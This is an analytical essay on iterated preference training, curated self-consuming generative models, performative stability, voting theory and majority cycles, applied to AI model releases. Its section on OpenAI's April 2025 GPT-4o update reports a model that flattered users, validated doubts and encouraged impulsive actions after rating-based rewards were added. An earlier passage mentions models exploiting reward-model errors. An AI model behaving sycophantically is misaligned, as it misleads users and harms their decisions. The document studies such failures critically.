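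Developers can also use an anchor that combines the original model with the latest one. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses an anchor proportional to base(y)^α · latest(y)^(1−α), where α is the weight on the original model. With a constant reward, repeating that update leads to the same policy as a fixed anchor with β/α in place of β. An α of 1/2 therefore doubles the eventual effect of the feedback, and an α of 1/10 multiplies it by ten.

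| Rounds | Share of A, fixed anchor | Share of A, α = ½ | Share of A, moving anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 5 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Limit | 60% | 69% | 100% |

With a moving anchor, the process converges, but to a model that no longer gives the minority's answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that the limit is the base model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. The base model's only lasting influence is to determine which outputs are available and the proportions among those that tie for the top score. Even if the base model had given answer B 90 percent of the time, A would overtake it in the sixth round.

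Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the latest one, over four simulated rounds. They trained a small language model, and a much larger reward model stood in for the human judges. Each round's new comparisons were between outputs of the latest model. The most reliable method was to restart from the original model each round, as Anthropic researchers had done in 2022, and to fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Its gains shrank after the third round. Runs that continued from the latest model drifted further from the original, and those that had learned to exploit errors in the reward model early on did not recover. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a model can gain from further training. Their results support restarting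 from a fixed model, but they used a single simulated judge with constant opinions, so they could not test what happens to people in a minority.

### Collapse without a reward model

People's choices can also shape the next model without a reward model or anchor. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in public datasets that developers may use to train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when this kind of curation repeats.

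In their model, the current generator produces K outputs at random. A person picks one of them, with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next generator learns to imitate only the picks. If it does so perfectly, the probability of an output x changes from p_t(x) to

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where H(x) = average of K e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})})

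The average is over K − 1 other outputs drawn at random from the same generator. H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against them. An output with a 1/K chance of winning therefore keeps the same probability, and one with a higher chance becomes more common.

Take the 60/40 example with K = 2. In the first round, a quarter of the pairs contain two copies of A. Half contain one of each, and A wins 60 percent of those. A's share rises from 50 to 55 percent, and after ten rounds it reaches 89 percent. Larger pools make the effect stronger, since H can never exceed K. As K grows without limit, the update approaches

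p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(r(x))

This is the moving-anchor formula with β = 1. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of such curation are equivalent to one round of RLHF from the original model with a penalty weight of 1/t, or β = t in the notation used here. The penalty therefore weakens each round without anyone deciding to weaken it.

They also prove that the process collapses. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(r), divided by the highest attainable value of exp(r). The average can therefore stop rising only when every remaining output has the same reward. If the original generator gives some probability to the best outputs, the process converges to the original generator restricted to those outputs.

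Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choice, and retrained the generator on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes. Another test rewarded images that the classifier could place confidently in any class. This reward favours no class explicitly, but the class proportions still drifted apart because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) later found the same drift towards airplanes when the simulated choices favoured them. A formula made the choices in both papers, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how consistently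 people choose.

Mixing in reference data, from real images or the original generator, prevents the collapse. In the 60/40 example with large pools, if half of each round's training data reflects the original even split, A's share settles at 59 percent. If only a tenth does, it settles at 87 percent. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference for any number of rounds if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of pictures to choose from. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter. This condition may be stricter than necessary. The collapse theorem assumes that a single reward describes everyone's choices, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* shows that curation by several rewards can reduce the loss of diversity.

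### When the feedback depends on the model

The results so far assume that the reward stays the same from round to round. In practice, a new model gets different comparisons, if only because it produces different outputs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that influence the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the latest data, does the model eventually stop changing?

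Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Retraining chooses the next parameters to minimise the average loss on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it generates. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable model if

ε · s / γ < 1

Here ε is the data's sensitivity, the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness s limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. (The paper writes s as β, which is unrelated to the β in RLHF.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εs/γ. When that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

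In a simplified version of the paper's coin-flip example, the best parameter for the next round is always 0.2 + 0.25θ, where θ is the current parameter. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, closing three quarters of the remaining gap each time and settling at about 0.267. But a bank that took its own influence into account would choose 0.4, where the predictions are most accurate after people have responded to them. So a stable model need not be the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst available.

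If any of the three conditions fails, retraining can oscillate forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, every outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half, and 1 when it is lower. The retrained prediction so alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists.

Large neural networks do not satisfy the curvature condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that a language model will settle. But the same reasoning works in a small example of preference training. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The anchor is fixed and produces all three equally often. Each round, the developer fits a new reward model to an unlimited number of comparisons among the latest model's outputs.

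An even mix of the three outputs stays the same from round to round, because all three get the same score. If a model produces slightly too much a, output c is compared more often with a, the output it beats most often, so c's score rises and the next model produces more c. That raises b's share in the following round, and then a's again. Solving the Bradley–Terry conditions for small deviations from an even mix shows that each round multiplies the deviation by about 0.38β, so it quickly disappears when β is 1 and grows when β is above about 2.6. If β is 5 and the first model produces 50 percent a and 25 percent each of b and c, the models end up in a three-round cycle of about 95 percent c, then 95 percent b, then 95 percent a.

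A fixed anchor therefore guarantees a stable result only when the reward is constant or the training is gentle enough. In this example, a moving anchor adds each round's change to the old deviation, so the deviation grows for any value of β and the model never returns to the even mix.

A developer can give up on a single stable model and look for a stable collection of models instead. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the developer deploy a model drawn at random from a collection. The collection counts as stable if no single replacement would have done better on average on the data that the drawn models produced. They prove that such collections exist no matter how abruptly the data change in response to the deployed model, and that a broad family of learning algorithms finds them. One of these algorithms, Hedge, multiplies each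 option's probability by the exponential of a small constant times its latest reward. Training with a moving anchor and a small β does the same. In a preference cycle, then, the latest model may never settle even though the collection of all past versions comes close to stability. When the stricter conditions of the original theorem hold, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to turn a stable collection into one stable model.

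Randomising is not enough when a model's actions also change the situations it faces later. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives an example in which every collection of policies leaves room for a substantially better replacement. Stability against arbitrary replacements requires a limit on how much the model can alter how one situation leads to the next, and even with that limit a gap can remain. No such limit is needed on how people's ratings respond to the model. This suggests that the guarantee suits single questions and answers better than long conversations or multi-step tasks. The equilibria also change if people's preferences shift in response to the model, as in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

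### The owner and the public

Curation often involves two parties who want different things. A company filters its model's outputs before training on them, and users then decide which of the released model's outputs to share and preserve. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) treats this process as a repeated social choice between the company, called the Owner, and the users, called the Public.

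In each round, the Owner draws a pool of outputs and selects from it according to a reward r_O, using the choice rule from Ferbach and colleagues' model. The next model learns from the selected outputs. The Public then draws a pool from the new model and selects according to its own reward, r_P, and these selections join the dataset. Over time, curated outputs far outnumber the original data, so nothing acts as an anchor.

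The long-run result depends on how the two parties' favourite outputs overlap, where a party's favourites are those that get its highest reward:

| Overlap between favourites | What survives, according to the paper |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partial | Only the outputs that are favourites of both |
| None | The Owner's favourites, narrowed to those that the Public likes best |

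In all three cases, the survivors keep their original relative proportions and everything else disappears exponentially fast. Falahati and colleagues call the first case a consensus trap, because agreement speeds up the loss of diversity. They describe the second as a lowest common denominator. In the third, the Public can only choose among the options the Owner leaves open, which they attribute to the Owner moving first. Falahati's later thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (2026), also gives the order of curation a critical role.

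### Does moving first decide the outcome?

The paper's equations, as written, do not support the owner-first result. The analysis assumes that the next model exactly matches the Owner's selection and that the Owner's next pool comes from that model, so the Public's selections never affect the model's probabilities, even though they enter the dataset. If the Owner likes two outputs equally and the Public likes only one of them best, the Owner's selection leaves their proportions unchanged in every round. Both outputs therefore survive, but under the theorem for partial overlap only the shared favourite should. The Public's selections can have influence only if they feed into the next model.

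Suppose they do. With large pools, the Owner's selection multiplies each output's probability by exp(r_O), and the Public's then multiplies it by exp(r_P). After both, and rescaling,

p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x))

The order makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product either way. After T rounds, the factor is exp(T(r_O + r_P)), so the limit contains the outputs with the highest sum of rewards. If the two parties share any favourites, those have the highest possible sum, and the paper's first two results hold. Identical rewards double the exponent, which also confirms that agreement speeds up the collapse. The third result fails. Take three outputs:

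| Output | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's theorem predicts x, the Owner's only favourite, but the combined update leads to y. From equal starting probabilities, y's share rises to 58 percent after one round and more than 99.9 percent after ten. The outcome here depends on how much each party cares, not on who goes first.

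The owner-first result therefore needs an extra assumption. One option is a strict veto, so that the Public sees only the Owner's favourites. Another is that the Owner's preferences are so strong that it always loses more than the Public gains when another output replaces one of its favourites. The table fails this second condition, because the Owner loses 1 and the Public gains 2 when y replaces x. Some companies impose something like a veto on certain content, and the theorem may describe the outcome well there, but it poorly describes a company with only a mild preference for a particular style.

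With small pools, the order in which the parties choose can matter a little. Suppose both parties choose between pairs of outputs, the Owner picks A over B 60 percent of the time, and the Public picks B over A 60 percent of the time. If A and B start with equal shares, the Owner raises A's share to 55 percent and the Public lowers it to 50.05 percent. That advantage accumulates, and A reaches 90 percent after roughly 170 rounds. If the Public went first, B would win instead. But if the Public picks B 75 percent of the time, B takes over even when the Owner goes first.

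### The experiments fit both accounts

Falahati and colleagues tested their results in two simulations. In the first, outputs were points on a plane, and each party gave a reward of 1 to points inside its own circle and a penalty that grew with distance to points outside it. They retrained a simple statistical model on the selected points for 100 rounds. When the circles did not overlap, the points gathered in the part of the Owner's circle nearest the Public's, as the theorem predicts.

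The sum of the two rewards predicts nearly the same result. With the circles used in the paper, the sum reaches the same maximum at two points, the near edge of the Owner's circle and the near edge of the Public's. Gathering at the Owner's edge is therefore consistent with either explanation. A compromise region that both parties found nearly as good as their own favourites would have distinguished the explanations, but the simulation had none.

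The second simulation used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with sentence length as the only preference. When the Owner's and the Public's preferred ranges did not overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper's text gives the Owner's range as one to three words, but the caption of the results figure gives three to four. The result confirms the theorem only if the caption is right, because four words is then the Owner's favourite length closest to what the Public wants. If the text is right, four words is a compromise outside the Owner's favourites, which contradicts the theorem. Both simulations show outputs concentrating on a narrow range, which is the least disputed of the paper's claims.

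### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The paper's best-known result says that when the parties' favourites differ, no recursive curation of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the Owner likes best and outputs that only the Public likes best both keep a share in the long run.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two parties' rewards does not change the outcome.
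- Independence from the start: any two initial models that cover all outputs lead to the same limit.

This theorem still holds after the update is corrected. Both kinds of output can last only if they tie for the highest sum. But tied outputs keep their original proportions, so the limit depends on the initial model. Coverage and independence therefore conflict on their own, and with large pools the argument does not need the symmetry condition.

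Falahati and colleagues describe the trade-off as a mathematical necessity, not an artefact of design. That holds only in their setting, where the original data become negligible. In the earlier 60/40 example, if reference data always make up half of the training data, the model settles at 59 percent A wherever it starts, and both answers survive. If the reward in that example were the sum of an Owner's and a Public's rewards, their influence would also be symmetric. The outcome still depends on the reference data, so someone has to choose them and defend the choice, but the developer can make it openly.

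According to a related theorem in the paper, asymmetric sequential curation cannot combine equal influence for whoever moves first or second, a unique outcome, and Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative would help one party without hurting the other. With large pools, the combined update has all three properties unless there is an exact tie. The order has no effect, only one output has the highest sum, and an alternative that helped one party without hurting the other would need an even higher sum, which is impossible.

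### Would exaggeration pay?

Falahati and colleagues also prove that neither party can gain by misreporting its reward. This follows from the owner-first result. The Owner always gets one of its favourites, so it has nothing to gain by lying, and the Public can do no better than to choose honestly among those favourites. The rule is a dictatorship in which the second party breaks the first party's ties. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also leads us to expect a dictatorship when a rule is safe from manipulation.

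Once both selections feed the next model, selecting honestly may no longer be a party's best strategy. In the example with x, y and z, suppose the Owner acts as if its rewards were three times as large, 9, 6 and 0, by picking its preferred output much more consistently than its real preferences justify. The sums become 9 for x, 8 for y and 3 for z, so the process converges to x. The Owner's true reward rises from 2 to 3, and the Public's falls from 2 to 0.

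The Public can also triple its rewards. The sums are then 9, 12 and 9, and y wins again. Neither party gains anything over honest choices, but the model collapses onto y three times as fast.

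## Do repeated elections keep the winner answerable to voters?

In the curation model, the Public could choose among outputs but could not replace the Owner. Voters in a democracy can remove officeholders, and political economists have studied how well the threat of removal works when elections are repeated. In their models, voting is retrospective, meaning that voters ignore promises and re-elect an incumbent whose performance in office met a threshold.

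### Setting the threshold

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagined an officeholder who profits from public spending, for instance through contractors' campaign contributions, and so wants more of it than the public does. Voters all want the same level of spending, and they re-elect the incumbent only if spending stays within a limit they set.

An incumbent who obeys the limit gives up some income now to keep the office for another term. Let M be the most an incumbent can make from the office each year on top of the salary s. Let w be the pay in an ordinary job, r the rate at which the incumbent discounts the future, and τ the length of a term in years. The strictest limit that the incumbent will still obey leaves a yearly gain of

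M(1 − e^(−rτ)) + (w − s)e^(−rτ)

If the salary equals ordinary pay and r is 5 percent, the incumbent can take 18 percent of M under four-year terms and just under 10 percent under two-year terms. If voters allow less than that, the incumbent takes the full M and accepts defeat. A higher salary also gives voters more control, because the incumbent then has more to lose.

Voters lose control of an incumbent in a final term, when the incumbent has no re-election to lose. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that voters who foresee this will refuse to grant a known last term, which makes the term before it the last one, and so on. Ferejohn therefore assumed that elections continue indefinitely. He also assumed that voters see results but not effort, which makes control harder.

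In Ferejohn's model, performance is effort multiplied by luck, and the incumbent learns the luck before choosing the effort. Suppose luck is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and staying in office is worth G units of effort to the incumbent. Reaching the voters' threshold for re-election, K, takes effort K/luck, which is worthwhile only if luck is at least K/G. The voters' average result is therefore K(1 − K/G). A threshold of 0.1G gives them only 0.09G because the incumbent has to achieve so little, and a threshold of 0.9G gives them the same because the incumbent usually makes no effort. The best threshold is G/2, which the incumbent meets half the time.

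This calculation treats G as fixed, which is also the mistake in Ferejohn's solution. Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed in a comment on the paper that future thresholds affect what the office is worth today. Voters who promise to be more lenient later make the office more valuable and get more effort from the incumbent now. In the example with uniform luck, if a defeated incumbent can never return, the best thresholds fall over time and the chance of re-election rises from 50 percent towards 68 percent.

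### Voters who compete with each other

So far, the voters have all wanted the same thing, but Ferejohn also considered voters who each care only about their own share of what the government produces. Suppose three voters each demand 10 units in return for their vote. The incumbent needs only two votes, so two voters get 10 and the third gets nothing. The third voter would do better to ask for 9, because the incumbent would then choose that voter over one who asks for 10. Whoever misses out next has a reason to ask for 8. The bidding stops only when all three demand nothing, and the incumbent wins without making any effort. Challengers can't help, because voters have no reason to believe that a challenger would behave differently once in office.

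Voters regain control over the incumbent if they agree to judge the incumbent by total output. Moving benefits from one voter to another doesn't change the total, so the incumbent can no longer play voters off against each other. But voters still have to agree on this measure, and candidates will tempt groups to abandon it. Ferejohn suggests that the control voters gain from judging total output may explain why surveys find many people voting on the national economy instead of their own finances.

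A developer who releases a new version of an AI model whenever most users prefer it also needs only a majority. The bidding has no close counterpart here, because people who rate answers don't set demands or see what others would accept. But the developer can still win majority approval for a version that makes the product much worse for everyone else.

### Majorities can lead anywhere

Political scientists often represent policies as points in a space with one dimension per issue, and assume that voters prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal. With two or more dimensions, it is usually true that every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. Whoever chooses the alternatives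 and their order can therefore get any policy chosen, even if everyone votes honestly. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to almost any pair of policies under much weaker assumptions about preferences. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

A developer who compares each new version only with the current one controls this kind of agenda. Suppose a chatbot's versions differ in warmth and answer length, and its users form three equally large groups. With the two traits plotted on two axes, the groups' ideals are at (0, 2), (1.73, −1) and (−1.73, −1), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The original version is at the centre. The table shows each version's distance from each group's ideal, so lower numbers are better.

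| Version | Position | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups that prefer it to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
| First release | (0, −1.9) | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2 and 3 |
| Second release | (3.3, 0) | 3.86 | 1.86 | 5.13 | 1 and 2 |
| Third release | (−3.3, 3.8) | 3.76 | 6.95 | 5.05 | 1 and 3 |

Each release beats its predecessor two to one, yet all three groups prefer the original to the third release. Everyone answered honestly and kept the same preferences throughout. In each vote, the new release was at most about 0.1 closer to the ideals of the two groups that preferred it, but between 1.9 and 5.1 further from the losing group's ideal.

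Testing new versions against older ones as well would have helped, since the original also beats the second release by two to one. But it would not have produced a clear winner, because these three versions already form a majority cycle in which the first release beats the original, the second beats the first, and the original beats the second.

McKelvey's theorem shows that such paths exist, but not that anyone is likely to follow them. Feld, Grofman and Miller replied in *Limits on Agenda Control* that votes move much more easily towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The example partly supports them, because each outward step needed a carefully placed alternative that two groups only barely preferred.

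### Requiring more than a bare majority

One safeguard is to give the current version an advantage. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, studied voters who switch only if the alternative is closer to their ideal by more than a set amount. The amount needed to prevent cycles depends on how lopsided opinion is, which Tovey measures by the radius of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half the voters on each side, counting those on the line. If the amount is more than twice this radius, cycles are impossible, and any sequence of successful proposals reaches an unbeatable one within a known number of steps.

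In the chatbot example, the radius is 1, so the guarantee requires an improvement of more than 2 units. Requiring an improvement of 0.2 units would have blocked all three releases, but it would not rule out every cycle.

Tovey also shows that requiring a large enough supermajority rules out cycles. With three equal groups, all three must agree, so any one of them can block an improvement. Both safeguards favour the original version, which makes its faults harder to fix.

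A challenger could instead seek the largest possible win. In Kramer's *A dynamical model of political equilibrium* (1977), two parties take turns, and each challenger adopts the platform that would win the most votes against the incumbent's. Kramer proved that the platforms approach the minmax set, which contains the policies that would lose by the smallest margin to their strongest rival.

In the example, the minmax set is the triangle formed by the three groups' ideals. At most two groups can prefer the same alternative to a version inside the triangle, but for any version outside it, there is an alternative that all three prefer. The first release is outside, so a developer seeking the most votes would next move to somewhere like (0, −1), which all three groups prefer to the first release, rather than to the second release, which only two prefer.

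Tovey finds two weaknesses in Kramer's result. Challengers can win with arbitrarily small changes, so the platforms may hardly move. Once a platform is inside the minmax set, the next one can also leave it, just as the first release left the triangle.

The parties in Kramer's model also consider only the next election, and voters believe their platforms. Ferejohn objects that an incumbent who is bound to lose to the next challenger has no reason to keep any promises. This is less of a problem for AI, because people can try a new version before the developer releases it, though they may judge it too quickly.

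### A lottery instead of a winner

If majority preferences form a cycle, then whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another one. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a procedure that settles on a mix of options instead. An urn holds balls, each labelled with an option. Each round, two balls are drawn, and a randomly chosen voter picks the option they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round. The losing ball is relabelled with the winning option, and both balls go back in the urn. Occasionally, one ball is drawn and given a random label instead, so that no option disappears for good.

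Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn holds enough balls and random relabelling is rare enough, the mix of balls in the urn is close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no option would on average win more than half the votes against one drawn at random from the lottery. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. In a symmetrical three-way cycle, each option gets a third.

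For the four chatbot versions, the maximal lottery gives the original and the first two releases a one-third chance each, and never picks the third release, which everyone likes less than the original. But the lottery depends only on how many people prefer each option, not how strongly. A user's average distance from their ideal is about 2.7 under this lottery, while keeping the original would leave everyone at 2.

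The urn process needs little input from voters. In one simulation with 900 voters, 50 balls and a majority favourite, the favourite held at least 90 percent of the balls from round 177 onwards, except in three rounds. By then only 160 voters had been consulted. Voters can also join, leave or change their minds, because the urn moves towards the maximal lottery for current preferences from any starting point. But the theorem concerns the long run, and a bad option can still win many rounds in a short run. Voters who care only about the current round do best by reporting their preferences honestly, though Brandl and Brandt concede that far-sighted voters may be able to gain by misreporting.

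The urn is closely related to the retraining processes described earlier. If nobody relabels any balls and the urn starts with equal numbers of each option, each option's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. Curation from pairs of outputs is like relabelling the whole urn at once. It multiplies each option's share by 1 plus the option's average majority margin against the current mix.

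With these larger steps, a small departure from equal shares among the three versions in the cycle grows by about 1.8 percent each round, so the shares spiral away from the maximal lottery. If the developer fills 2 percent of each round's training data with equal amounts of all three, the departure slowly shrinks instead.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a goal for AI alignment. Heymann's *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (March 2025) adapts the urn process to AI systems so that the result can depend on the user's context. A language model's answers are already chosen partly by chance, so a lottery over answers is easier to accept than a lottery over presidents. Halpern and colleagues describe a related method, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a single score. Maximal lotteries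 are the equilibrium strategies of a two-player game in which each player picks an option and the payoff is the majority margin, so Nash learning without an anchor also targets a maximal lottery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong when a release depends on users' immediate reactions. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it in unusual detail.

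The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

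By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong with its update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions contributed to the reversal, but OpenAI decided both to release the update and to reverse it.

The test in this episode measured the wrong thing. A majority cycle cannot explain the result, because a cycle needs at least three options and OpenAI was choosing between two versions. In a separate statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Retrospective voting assumes that voters can tell how well they have fared, but a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and a flattering answer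 can feel good even if it leads to a bad decision. A stricter threshold on the same ratings would have rewarded the same behaviour.

Ferejohn's remedy for divided voters was to judge incumbents by a shared measure of overall performance. OpenAI responded by promising to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests resemble Ferejohn's measure in that they assess the model's overall conduct, whereas a rating records one person's reaction to one answer. But OpenAI chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing, so they give users no more power over the company.

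### Rating, leaving and removing

User ratings don't bind a developer the way an election result binds an incumbent, because ratings are only one input to training and the developer decides how much weight they get. This discretion can help users, as when OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its user test, but it also means that users cannot force a withdrawal when the developer disagrees.

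Users can also leave. The developer would lose money, so the threat of their leaving works like the threat of defeat for Barro's politician. But even if most users leave, the model stays in place for everyone else. The threat is also weak if users have no good alternative or the developer expects them to come back. Ferejohn found the same weakness in two-party systems, where a party fears defeat less because it can expect to return to office soon.

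Some minorities may have more influence by leaving than by voting. A politician who is sure of a majority can ignore everyone else, but a company loses revenue whenever a paying customer leaves. A small group that pays well can therefore have considerable influence, though a group that uses the free service or depends on the product has much less.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a list of changes before each update and the option to defer or decline it. That option would let people keep a version they liked without deciding for anyone else. In the chatbot example, users who preferred the original could have kept it instead of being moved to the third release.

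Regular public consultation could give users a collective voice, but their influence would depend on what the developer commits to. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour and wanted to learn how people would like ChatGPT to evolve over time. The statement included no schedule or voting rule and did not commit the company to following the results, so the proposal was closer to a consultation than an election.

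*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a more concrete way to gather recurring input. Researchers first use many people's comparisons to learn a small set of basic reward functions, then represent each person by a few weights on those functions. A jury of these personal reward models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the one the system gives. When values change, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and adds jurors with new weights, without retraining the main model. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, and adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result under this rule.

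The prototype's jury had equal numbers of simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Jurors from earlier periods therefore keep voting according to past values unless they leave the jury. Freedman also proposes a sliding window of jurors and derives a limit on how far such a jury can lag behind current values.

New jurors still have to express their views through reward functions learned from the first group. If people start to care about something those functions can't represent, new weights won't capture it, and the developer will have to learn new functions. The developer also chooses the jurors, the voting rule and when to bring in new members. The jury's vote can decide each answer, but the procedure doesn't stop the developer from replacing the jury.

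## Can voters gain more by misreporting when there are many rounds?

Suppose a group decides one issue after another (temporal voting) using approval ballots, and each voter wants options they like to win as many rounds as possible. The most obvious rule picks the most-approved option in every round, regardless of earlier rounds. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) show in *Temporal Elections* that this rule is strategyproof. Because the rounds do not affect each other, a lie can only help a voter in the round in which they tell it. If an option they like would win that round with an honest ballot, they have nothing to gain by lying. Otherwise, an honest ballot already gives every option they like as much support as one ballot can, and extra approvals can only help options they don't want.

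Ignoring past rounds also makes the rule harsh on minorities. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, friends on a long trip choose 40 meals together. If 55 percent of them always prefer Asian food, the whole group eats Asian food 40 times. A rule that compensates people for past losses could divide the meals more fairly, but those losses have to be inferred from the ballots, so voters have a reason to misreport their preferences to appear to have lost more than they did.

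### Pretending to lose

In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study the simplest way for voters to gain by misreporting over many rounds. A voter free-rides by withholding approval from an option they like that will win anyway. The same option wins, but the voter is counted as having lost the round and so has more weight in later ones.

Suppose four voters use a rule that weights each ballot by 1/(1 + past wins), where a past win is an earlier round whose winner the voter approved on their ballot. All four want a in the first two rounds. In the third, voters 1 and 2 want b, and voters 3 and 4 want a. Ties go to a. The table compares honest voting with voter 1 falsely approving only b in the first round.

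| Round | Scores if all are honest | Winner | Scores if voter 1 free-rides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 4, b 0 | a | a 3, b 1 | a |
| 2 | a 2, b 0 | a | a 2.5, b 0 | a |
| 3 | a 2/3, b 2/3 | a | a 2/3, b 5/6 | b |

In the third round, voter 1 has a weight of 1/2 and everyone else has 1/3. Voter 1 therefore gets their preferred result in all three rounds instead of two. Voter 2 also benefits, while voters 3 and 4 each lose a round they would have won.

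The trick works less well when more voters use it. If voter 3 also approves only b in the first round, a still wins that round on the tie-break, the two sides are level again in the third round, and nobody gains. If voter 2 then does the same, b wins the first round by three votes to one, although all four voters wanted a.

Lackner and colleagues prove that voters can gain by free-riding under every rule in two large families, except the rule that maximises total approvals. One family, the Thiele rules, gives a voter's later wins no more value than their earlier ones, as in the example. The other ranks voters from least to most satisfied and gives each position in the ranking its own weight. The result holds whether the rule picks winners one round at a time or for all rounds together.

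All of these rules need a record of who approved what, which pooled feedback on AI models usually lacks. This form of free-riding would therefore become possible only if a developer began to compensate people whose preferences had lost.

### When free-riding backfires

Extra weight can come at the wrong time. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and a rule that, in each round, picks the option that makes the lowest win total among the voters as high as possible. Ties go to option a. The table shows what each voter really wants.

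| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
| Voter 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
| Voter 4 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Voter 5 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Winner if all are honest | a | a | a | b | b |
| Winner if voter 1 free-rides in round 2 | a | a | b | a | a |

With honest ballots, voter 1 wins rounds 2, 4 and 5. If voter 1 pretends to want b in round 2, the rule counts voter 1 as having no wins and gives voter 1 a win in round 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then have one recorded win each. No option in round 4 or 5 pleases all three, so the worst-off voter's total stays at one whichever option wins. The tie-break chooses a both times, and voter 1 ends with two wins instead of three.

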